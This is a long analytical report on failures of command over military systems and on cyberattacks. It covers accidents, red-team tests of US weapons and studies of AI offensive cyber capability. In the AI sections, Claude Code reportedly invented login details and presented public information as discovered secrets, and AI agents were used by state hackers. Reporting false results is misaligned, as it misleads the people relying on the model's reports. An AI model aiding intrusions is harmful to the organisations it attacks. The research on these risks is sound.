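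Other reporting blames commanders. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior officers, for the sake of "expediency", bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials also blamed people.

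These accounts can all be true if the staff who trusted Maven and the commanders who dismissed the warnings were different people. But if the commanders knew the data were stale, updating Maven's data might not have saved the school. None of the reporting shows that AI chose the school by itself. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

A later experiment suggests that staff may not be able to rely on AI to notice such a mistake. The testing company Vals gave AI models satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025 that showed a wall between the school and the neighbouring compound, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). However, Vals did not ask the models to check old records, and the experiment does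 not show that any of them played a part in the strike.

The missiles evidently went where the military had aimed them, so in the narrow sense the United States never lost command of them. But its list of targets was unreliable, and the people using the list apparently didn't know that.

### Weapons that stop answering, or start by themselves

On 23 October 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III nuclear missiles, a ninth of the country's land-based force, for about 45 minutes. A circuit card had come loose in an underground launch centre. The centre's computer began sending signals out of turn and interfered with the other launch centres on the same network. The crews noticed because the missiles stopped reporting their status, and they restored contact by taking launch centres off the network. The Air Force said that it could still have launched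 the missiles from an aircraft. But Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, pointed out in 2017 that the crews could not have known during the outage whether someone else was trying to launch the missiles.

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile. The missile, which had no warhead, crossed into Pakistan and flew about 124 kilometres in under four minutes before crashing near the town of Mian Channu. It damaged property but killed nobody. Pakistan's air force had tracked it, but India admitted the launch only two days later, and at first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. An official inquiry found that officers had not followed standard procedure, and the government dismissed three of them. The Indian air force later told a court that the crew had left the missile's combat connectors attached.

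In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when the boats rejected their inputs and idled, according to The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025). The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at over a dozen. The boats ran Lattice, software made by the defence company Anduril. Personnel towed boats to shore until 9 a.m. the next day, according to a passage of the Journal's report reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. Four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration.

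Anduril replied that the reported failures were a tiny fraction of thousands of tests. Idling is also a fail-safe response, and the Navy says it handled the exercise safely. But boats that stop during an exercise are a hazard to nearby vessels, and in a battle the enemy could attack them before tugs arrived.

On 23 June 2025, a different drone boat capsized the vessel towing it out of a Californian harbour. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the Navy as saying that the drone had received an "inadvertent command". Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. An operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled a safety lock, and the drone switched to autonomous mode while still on its tow rope. In that mode it had to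 stay 80 metres from every other object, including the towboat. It swerved back and forth, pulled the towboat over and threw the captain into the water.

The captain had no way of taking over the drone. Another captain steered his boat between the man and the drone, and a third boat picked him up. The incident took three minutes. The Navy's test programme then added a physical button to block such commands. Within weeks, though, another drone boat stalled during a test, and a second one ran into it and vaulted over its deck, according to Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025).

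### Who may give the order

In other cases the weapons worked, but it was unclear who could order their use. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet Union had roughly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons on the island. None had locks that needed a code from Moscow. In July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had reportedly told the commander, General Issa Pliyev, that he could use some of them against an American landing if he lost contact with Moscow. The defence ministry drafted this permission in writing, but the minister never signed it. On 22 October, as the crisis began, Moscow told Pliyev not to use nuclear weapons, and it repeated the ban on 27 October. American officials planning an invasion did not know that he had these weapons, and they learned about his earlier permission only in 1992.

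Pliyev's nuclear weapons stayed in storage, but Moscow did lose control of his air defences. On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane flew over Cuba. When two of Pliyev's deputies could not reach him, they ordered, without asking Moscow, a missile battery to shoot the plane down. All the radars and missiles involved worked correctly, and the pilot died.

In August 1991, coup plotters including the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev, the lawful commander of Soviet forces, at his villa in Crimea. They disconnected his telephones and the link to the briefcase through which he could authorise a nuclear launch. Yazov and the chief of the general staff each had a briefcase too. For about three days, Gorbachev could neither order a launch nor forbid one. The coup collapsed on 21 August after army units refused to storm the Russian parliament and some senior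 officers, including the head of the air force, turned against it, with technical safeguards playing little part.

### Are such failures inevitable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one step follows another so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. Sooner or later, small failures in such a system will combine into a large one. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds parts that can interact with the rest.

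The capsized towboat fits Perrow's theory very well. It is sensible for a drone boat to keep 80 metres from everything around it, and to be towed out of a harbour with its autonomy off. One mistaken message combined the two, and the boat tried to move away from a vessel it was tied to. The F.E. Warren failure also fits well, because the network linking the launch centres allowed one loose card to cut contact with all 50 missiles.

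The Berkeley group that developed high-reliability theory, which included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, was more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory suggests. They credited overlapping checks, constant training, a willingness to learn from mistakes and leaders who put safety first. They also found that people on the spot had the authority to act. On a carrier's deck, even the most junior sailor can stop a landing.

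Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested high-reliability theory and normal accident theory on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected high-reliability theory to do well because there had been no accidental nuclear war, but he found a series of near misses, some of them caused by the safeguards themselves. In the 1960s the Strategic Air Command kept a bomber in the air near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the base suddenly went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from Thule with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base, the crash could have been mistaken for an attack.

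Sagan also doubted that the military learned from its mistakes. During the Cuban crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba because a test tape was running as a satellite came into view. Seventeen years later NORAD again mistook a test for an attack. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, defence officials blamed a chip or a misplaced tape because they didn't want to admit organisational failings.

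The false alarms partly support both theories. NORAD sent up fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980, so it had learned something. In 1981 GAO expected the technical changes to prevent a repeat of either year's errors, but by 1985 it had found that false reports were continuing. High-reliability theorists can fairly answer that they never expected machines to be perfect, and that officers kept recognising the false reports. Neither theory predicts how many near misses there should be, so Sagan can count each one as a warning and an optimist can count it as a success.

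Perrow's theory is less useful for Minab because the lapses there were not hidden interactions. Officials described several small lapses that combined, which sounds like his kind of accident, but an analyst had noticed that the site had changed, and commanders reportedly overrode explicit warnings because they were in a hurry. Perrow's idea of coupling still helps to explain the result, because the military itself tightened the coupling when it cut hours of checking to minutes.

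Neither theory explains much about the coup, or about a commander whose authority rested on a conversation. Cuba is a particular problem for the high-reliability view. Giving authority to people on the spot works on a carrier's deck because a junior sailor can only use it to halt operations, but Pliyev's deputies used theirs to order an attack.

### What changes when somebody causes the failure on purpose

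Officers recognised the 1980 alarms as false mostly because the errors looked random. A faulty chip that scattered 2s among the zeros could not produce a plausible attack pattern or show the same picture to every command post. An attacker who understood the system would try to do both. If the attacker succeeded, the only remaining clue would be that the satellites and radars had detected no attack, and that would help only if the attacker had not compromised them too. The officers' experience at recognising nonsense supports high-reliability theory, but it would help much less against a careful deception.

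Accidents also happen at random times. Sagan pointed out that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have had worse results if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. An attacker can wait for those conditions. Petrov doubted his alarm partly because it showed only five missiles, but an attacker could make a false alarm show 500.

An attacker might not want anyone to believe a false alarm. He could cause repeated false alarms until crews stopped reacting, the danger Brown described to Carter, and then launch a real attack. Hart and Goldwater had noticed "an air of confusion" even after the officers recognised the stray data as false. They asked whether the command posts could have coped if a real attack had followed, but left the question open.

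The lessons about people carry over better. A crew that accepts whatever its software reports will accept an attacker's false report too. The towboat's captain would have been just as helpless if an enemy had sent the command. As at F.E. Warren, crews may not be able to tell an attack from an accident while it is happening, so they need to be able to take over or disconnect a system without knowing the cause.

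Some repairs protect against both accidents and attackers. In June 1980, SAC's screens showed false warnings of incoming missiles while NORAD's stayed clear. NORAD's screens received their data by another route, and NORAD could not see what its computers were sending to the other command posts. It then added a display of its outgoing messages. Before that, an intruder who forged messages at the same point could have alarmed SAC without anything unusual appearing at NORAD. Afterwards, the intruder would also have had to falsify the new display.

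## What have attackers and official testers achieved against military and security systems?

Attacks on military systems are harder to study than accidents. Investigators can usually question everyone involved in an accident, but after an attack, the attacker wants to keep its methods secret so it can use them again, and the victim often doesn't want to admit how much it lost. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from anonymous officials, boastful governments and journalists who can't check what they hear.

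The best-known cases are listed below with what the attackers achieved or allegedly achieved. A case is confirmed if the victim or the attacker has described it publicly and outsiders could check the main facts. It is reported if officials have described it without publishing evidence, disputed if another explanation fits about as well, and suspected if investigators have not settled whether there was an attack. None of the cases is publicly known to have involved AI.

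| Case | Outcome | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian air defences, 2007 | Deceived or disabled | Disputed |
| US drone lost over Iran, 2011 | Deceived | Disputed |
| Viasat satellite modems, 2022 | Disabled, by command | Confirmed |
| US wiretap systems, disclosed in 2024 | Watched | Confirmed |
| Iranian air defences, June 2025 | Disabled | Reported |
| Venezuelan air-defence radar, January 2026 | Disabled | Reported |
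| Iranian communications and sensors, from February 2026 | Disabled | Reported |
| Freezers on US bases, August 2026 | Disabled, perhaps by command | Suspected |

### Spying

US law requires telephone companies to build their networks so that the authorities can tap a line with court approval. In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into the systems that carriers use for these taps. A month later the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had stolen call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. China denies involvement.

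A foreign intelligence service that can see whom the FBI is wiretapping can warn its own spies. Nobody has published evidence that the hackers added, removed or altered a wiretap, so the known outcome was spying. The hackers were hard to remove, and in December 2024 officials could not say when the carriers' networks would be free of them.

Spies have also got into military networks, including classified Pentagon networks, where their malicious software spread in 2008. The following year, The Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had been watching live video from American Predator drones. The military had not encrypted the video signal, so the militants could watch it, but they could not steer the drones.

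In July 2025 hackers used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program, to break into the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Hack Hit Energy Dept, Nuclear Weapons Agency* (2025), the Department of Energy said that the hack had affected a very small number of systems. Office documents can be valuable to a spy, but access to the server that stores them does not by itself give an attacker control of nuclear weapons.

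### Disabling

Ukraine's military was among the customers of Viasat, an American satellite internet company. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded, attackers broke into the part of Viasat's network used to manage customers' modems. They sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory, disabling tens of thousands of them. Viasat published an account of the attack, outside researchers analysed the destructive software, and the United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

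The modems executed the commands because they came from the network's own management system, so the attackers did not need to forge them. The attack also did damage far from Ukraine. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, although they kept generating electricity.

The military effect is less clear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, said soon afterwards that there had been a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. He later said that the army had other links and used the satellite network mainly as a backup.

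The United States has recently become much more open about such attacks. On 22 June 2025 American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites, apparently without any Iranian air-defence battery firing at them. The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026) reports that unnamed officials partly credit hackers at US Cyber Command for this. Breaking into the air defences at the fortified sites would have been difficult, so the hackers attacked a device on another military system connected to them. One person familiar with the operation said that military systems often need many components to work together, so a weakness in any of them can disrupt the whole system. The officials would not say what the device was.

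This account is plausible, but it doesn't show how much the hackers contributed. Israel had been bombing Iranian air defences for nine days, and the Americans used B-2 bombers, which radars struggle to detect, so the batteries might not have fired even without the hackers.

Officials again described cyberattacks after US forces raided Caracas on 3 January 2026 and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Cyber Command said only that it was "proud to support" the operation, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that unnamed officials told The New York Times that hackers had interfered with air-defence radar, and had cut the city's power and restored it within minutes. If that is true, the hackers controlled part of the grid, because an attacker who only breaks equipment can't switch it back on.

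*The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (Brumfield, 2026) points to evidence that physical damage caused the power cuts. Videos and photographs show heavy damage to at least three substations, and some neighbourhoods near the base where the troops seized Maduro had no electricity for up to 36 hours. Hacking and bombing could both have played a part if hackers switched off most of the city while bombs destroyed particular substations.

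Venezuela's grid also fails without being attacked. *Layered Ambiguity*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI, says Maduro's government blamed the United States for a blackout in 2019, but most experts blamed decaying infrastructure and a fire that destroyed transmission lines. The claim about the radar rests entirely on statements by the attacker's officials.

After the attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, General Dan Caine, America's most senior military officer, told reporters that space and cyber operations had disrupted communications and sensor networks across the region and left Iran unable "to see, coordinate or respond effectively", according to Matishak's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*. Lawfare, a national-security publication, noted that such a detailed official acknowledgement was new.

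A former operator told Breaking Defense (2026) that hackers had probably played no part in disrupting Iran's early-warning or air-defence systems. The operator thought that the United States had probably used up much of its secret access in similar operations in 2019, and that the bombing of June 2025 had left Iran's air defences in poor condition. Caine spoke of communications and sensors in general, so both accounts may be right. However, Caine had reason to exaggerate, and RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* treats his account as a claim.

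Surprise and relatively weak opponents helped these operations. Erica Lonergan, a cyber policy researcher whom The Record interviewed, would not generalise from Iran and Venezuela to a conflict with China. According to Lawfare, such attacks have only a short time to make a significant difference once a war has started.

### The freezers

In late August 2026, freezers failed in grocery shops on American military bases. Military Times' *DOD confirms refrigeration disruption at military commissaries* (2026) listed seven affected bases, while a military page on social media counted at least 18 shops. Officials would not guess at the cause. At Fort Huachuca in Arizona, every freezer went into defrost mode overnight and all the frozen food spoiled.

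Two months later, four officials told Reuters that the Pentagon was treating the failures as a suspected hack, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon probes commissary freezer failures as possible hack* (2026). Reuters could not establish who might be responsible or whether investigators had reached any conclusions. The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed an attack, though its criminal investigators are leading a joint inquiry.

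The best evidence for a hack comes from France. In October attackers overrode the temperature controls on cooling units in more than 350 French establishments. They raised the temperature instead of cutting the power, and some units became so hot that they caught fire. The freezers at Fort Huachuca had also heated their contents. American investigators have contacted their French counterparts, but Reuters could not find out whether the American shops used the same brand of controller as many of the French establishments.

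If hackers did spoil the food, they took control of the freezers and made them do the opposite of what they were built for. One of the affected shops is at F.E. Warren, the base that lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles in 2010, but nothing in the reports connects the freezers to the missiles. The case is more worrying as a sign of how many devices on a base can be controlled over the internet.

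### Deceiving

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that was very likely a nuclear reactor, and returned safely. American industry and military sources told Aviation Week that Israel had probably used a technology like Suter, an American system for attacking air-defence networks from the air. Such a system supposedly lets its operator view enemy radar data and even steer the radars. If Israel did this, the raid would be the first known takeover of an air-defence system.

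There are simpler explanations than a hack. Aviation Week also reported that Israel had attacked a radar site near the Turkish border with bombs and electronic interference. In a 2012 New Yorker article, David Makovsky described standard electronic jamming. Syria claimed at the time that its air defences had fired at the aircraft. If that is true, the deception was incomplete. Israel admitted the strike in 2018 but has never confirmed a hack.

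The other disputed case is the loss of an RQ-170, a secret American surveillance drone that came down in Iran in December 2011. Iran showed it largely intact on television. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that his colleagues had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it switch to autopilot, and then sent it false satellite-navigation signals indicating that it was at its base in Afghanistan, so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction.

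In 2012 a team led by Todd Humphreys at the University of Texas used false navigation signals to divert a small civilian drone in a demonstration for the US government. But civilian signals are open to anyone, while American military receivers can use encrypted ones that are much harder to fake. The United States lost control of the American drone that ended up in Iran. Neither country has published flight data, so it's impossible to tell whether Iran misled the drone with false signals or found it after it came down for another reason.

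False signals have since become a routine weapon. On one night in November 2024, Ukraine's air force lost track of about 95 of the 188 drones Russia launched. It attributes many such losses to electronic interference, though some of the drones were probably decoys that ran out of fuel. Interference can defeat a drone in flight without anyone breaking into its computer or sending it an order.

### What testers did to American weapons

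Official testers have achieved far more than any known attacker. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reviewed tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development. Red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission to expose its weaknesses, found flaws that could endanger the mission in nearly every major weapon programme that underwent operational testing.

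In one test, a two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, where it could watch their screens in real time and manipulate the system. A third displayed a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

The testers used fairly basic methods. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several systems still had their commercial software's default passwords. A programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in a previous assessment, and the testers used the remaining flaws to take control again. Programme officials said they had found a solution but had not applied it because of a contractor's mistake.

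Operators often did not notice intrusions. One team worked for several weeks undetected, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity obvious. When testers made one system reboot, its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. On another system, intrusion detection software raised the alarm, but its warning light was always red and the operators had learned to ignore it. Officers recognised NORAD's false alarms in 1980 because the data looked strange, but strange behaviour was routine on these systems, so their operators missed real intrusions.

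For security reasons, the auditors did not name the systems. Readers can't tell whether "full control" covered a missile launcher or a ship's maintenance computer, or whether the testers could have fired anything. The programmes also had a chance to fix the flaws before the weapons entered service. One system kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or people with physical access to it.

Some programme officials told GAO that the tests were unrealistic because testers received more information about a system, and more access to it, than an enemy would have. Testers and officials from the National Security Agency disagreed, saying that the extra information partly made up for the testers' lack of time. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, they said, while a real enemy could spend months or years on a target. One team had only 41 hours for its test.

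The officials' objection is partly valid for the speed figures of one hour and one day, because a team with inside knowledge has a head start, but it is much weaker for the default passwords and 19 unfixed flaws. One Pentagon test official objected to the speed figures for the opposite reason, arguing that the difference between hours and days matters little when an enemy has months.

Other limits made the tests easier to withstand than a real attack. Testers could not attack a contractor's corporate network that one weapon relied on, and in another test they could not use classified networks as a way in. The tests generally left out industrial control equipment, and none of those GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts. Many programme officials still believed their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested.

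### The Pentagon's testing since then

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), also has red teams attack working military networks, usually during exercises. It warned in its fiscal 2014 report that a determined attacker could probably gain a foothold in most of them. By its fiscal 2018 report, red teams were having more trouble getting in and staying in, but DOT&E judged that potential enemies were improving at least as quickly.

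The latest results sound similar. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) covers more than 70 events across all major US military commands in the year to September 2025. The office reports that red teams are "finding it harder to gain and retain access". This could mean that the defences have improved, or that the testers have fallen behind, since the office adds in the same sentence that red teams need more resources to increase their abilities and carry out more assessments.

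Some findings point to better defences. Navy ships reported more intrusions when they had a cyber defence team on board and planned responses. During a nuclear exercise, the office saw measurable improvements in how Strategic Command combined information from separate NC3 networks to judge whether its missions were at risk. But it found gaps in how operators report incidents on highly classified networks, where an undetected intruder could presumably do the most harm.

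Teams also tried to get into secure buildings in nine missions, and at several sites they found weaknesses that would let an intruder reach the computers inside. This is a particular problem for systems like the invented battery, which is protected mainly by having no outside network connection.

DOT&E warns that cloud services let commanders share data far more easily, but also concentrate the risks of many missions on the same infrastructure. The thousand drones with the same checking software had a similar problem, because they all relied on one safeguard.

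In fiscal 2025, the office was still holding working groups on the methods and tools that red teams would need to attack AI-enabled systems. Three months after that year ended, Hegseth ordered new commercial AI models to be fielded quickly.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that much of its work was redundant and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the leading Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the remaining staff might be unable to oversee important programmes properly.

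The fiscal 2025 results can't settle this argument, because eight of the twelve months came before the cuts. The red teams mostly belong to other parts of the military, so the attacks can continue. But the office pays for many of them, chooses what to examine, and reports to Congress. A smaller staff may find it harder to do those jobs well.

### Comparing the tests with the attacks

The main advantage of tests over real attacks is that red teams record their failed attempts, while a foreign intelligence service that fails to break into a radar doesn't disclose it. Testers also know exactly what they did, so there is no dispute about whether a crash was an accident. Without GAO's review, the public would have little evidence that outsiders could take full control of a modern American weapon system.

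However, tests reveal little about what happens next. According to DOT&E, commands allow only controlled, low-impact attacks during exercises, because a more serious attack could spoil the training. If red teams sent forged orders to half the force, commanders might learn a lot, but it would ruin the exercise for everyone else. The Viasat attack showed effects that tests rarely can. It caused unplanned damage in another country, and the targeted army carried on using its other links.

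Real attacks also show what attackers want. Testers usually try to gain as much control as they can, to demonstrate the flaw. In Iran and Venezuela, the attacker wanted aircraft to get through safely, and disabling a radar serves that purpose as well as controlling it.

The evidence from both official tests and real attacks is selective. The tests in GAO's review covered weapons still in development, and some older weapons had entered service before the Pentagon took this kind of testing seriously. DOT&E now classifies its detailed results and gives them to network owners, so the public can see how many tests took place but not how often the testers succeeded. Outsiders mostly learn about real attacks only when the attacker boasts about them or the victim can't hide them.

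### How often has an attacker taken command?

There is no confirmed public case of an outsider breaking into a purpose-built weapon and making it fire. Aviation Week's sources said Israel could steer Syrian radars, but that claim is disputed. Even by the Iranian engineer's account, Iran did not send commands to the drone it captured, which flew to the wrong place on its existing instructions.

The confirmed takeovers involve other equipment. Viasat's modems carried some military traffic but were commercial products. Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. It may have destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. Most experts hold the United States and Israel responsible, but neither has ever admitted it.

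Attackers can gain the ability to command a system without using it. In 2011, a commission that advises Congress on China reported that someone had interfered with NASA's Terra satellite twice in 2008 and had completed every step needed to command it, but sent no commands.

Cheap drones are the main exception. Police forces and armies buy equipment that takes over the radio link of common commercial models and lands them, and both sides in Ukraine have turned such models into weapons. Hobby drone manufacturers have little reason to protect the link as carefully as an army protects its link to a missile launcher.

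The lack of confirmed cases is only moderate evidence that takeovers of military weapons are rare. If each takeover had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, there would be a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that two takeovers both stayed secret. The chance that all of them stayed secret would be 11% for ten takeovers and about 1% for twenty. On this assumption, it would be surprising if twenty takeovers had all stayed secret, but not if two had. The one-in-five figure is a guess, and it's probably too high for an attacker who has gained command of a weapon and is saving it for a war.

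## What does AI change for the attacker?

If unnamed officials are right about Iran and Venezuela, government hackers can disable air defences for the length of a raid. Security writers have long expected more, describing cyberattacks as strategic weapons that could decide a conflict. Michael Sulmeyer, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), gives three reasons why cyberattacks have almost always stayed tactical. Attackers could not confidently predict the effects of their operations, had to work within complex rules about who may know which secrets, and could not assemble enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer, a former head of cyber policy at the Pentagon writing for the research institute RAND, expects AI agents to change this, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts.

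An attacker who wanted to command the invented air-defence battery would need someone to find a way onto its network and learn how its unusual controllers work. That could take a skilled person months, and few states have many such people. If AI agents could do the same work, the attacker could target every battery in the country at once.

### Can AI stand in for experts?

RAND tested this for the UK government in a randomised trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 people cybersecurity challenges, including three simulated attacks that they had to carry through from start to finish. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1,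 and half worked without them.

AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed the attacks. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, perhaps because AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Half of the AI users had requests refused, and 40% of those users had to ask at least three more times.

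The trial was too small to rule out a real gain on easy attacks. If each group had 40 novices and the share who finished was 20% without AI and 38% with it, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The trial is better evidence about the hard attacks, because AI had plenty of room to help there and nearly everyone still failed.

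RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the earlier trial had eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful cyber knowledge into their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

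Between the two studies, the models had improved and were working as agents instead of chatbots. A chatbot gives advice that a person has to understand, carry out and correct, so a novice who can't tell why a step failed is stuck. An agent carries out the step itself, reads the error message and tries something else. Because both changes came together, comparing the two studies can't separate their effects. Even so, hackers were already using Claude Code for espionage in September 2025, the month the trial began, which suggests that chatbots were by then a poor guide to what AI could do for an attacker.

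The challenges contained no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may help defenders too, and that tests like theirs leave this out. They also saw one agent continue from where a different agent had stopped, which saved it time and money. If an owner only partly repairs a system after a break-in, the next attack may therefore be faster and cheaper.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on finding flaws in a real university network of about 8,000 computers. The study's own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine genuine flaws and ranked above nine of the ten professionals. Existing agents did worse than most of the professionals, so the software around a model evidently matters a great deal. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, against about $60 for a professional.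 However, ARTEMIS reported more flaws that did not exist than the professionals did, and it struggled with programs operated by clicking.

Attackers still need some expertise, but it may be of a different kind. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stand out for how well they organise AI agents to work together, rather than for their technical skill.

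### What the newest models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range requires a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed a seven-step attack on simulated industrial control equipment in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Of these tests, the industrial one is the most like an attack on a weapon, because a launcher also has controllers that move machinery.

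AISI built both of those networks with a route for the attacker to find. Its next network, Zero Energy, had no planted route and much stronger protections. Experts spent five months designing and securing it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, and expected it to stay difficult for a long time. The attacker had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research network.

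On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardened cyber range in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 15.4 hours or less, and the median cost was $168, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

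AISI's test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Its staff had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, some standard Windows protections were off, and a setup error let the models start further inside than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

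*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the outside testing company Irregular, found that the model succeeded in all of the company's individual tasks on attacking networks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required it to avoid detection, it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. Avoiding detection matters in attacks on weapons because an attacker who wants to command a battery in wartime may have to stay hidden in its network for months beforehand.

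Irregular also found that the model's attacks failed against "fully hardened targets". AISI also calls Zero Energy "hardened", so the two testers probably mean different things by the word. OpenAI's assessment is closer to AISI's. The company rated Astra "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework and one no earlier model had reached, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*. OpenAI defines this level as the ability, without human help, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal.

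OpenAI can refuse requests and ban users, but nobody can do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run in private. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, and it has since measured a narrower gap. It thinks open-weight models could match Astra's cyber abilities in 2027. If so, a company's safeguards delay attackers by about a year.

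### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers, who it believes worked for the Chinese state, had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including banks, technology companies and government agencies. The hackers breached several of them. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, according to Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025). People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes invented login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret it had discovered, so the hackers had to check its results.

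Eight months later, an attack on Taiwan's government needed less supervision. In early July 2026, up to eight AI agents at a time explored government networks for four days. They mapped 21 systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Tom's Hardware. The attackers then turned to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. When one approach failed, the platform assigned an agent to search the internet for alternatives.

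The Israeli security company Dream discovered the attack in an archive of the attackers' files, which contained messages in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Dream considers a link to China highly probable but did not name a group or a country. SC Media reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an AI-assisted attack without saying who was responsible. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, called the attack "near-autonomous" because people still selected the targets, set the objectives and assembled the tools.

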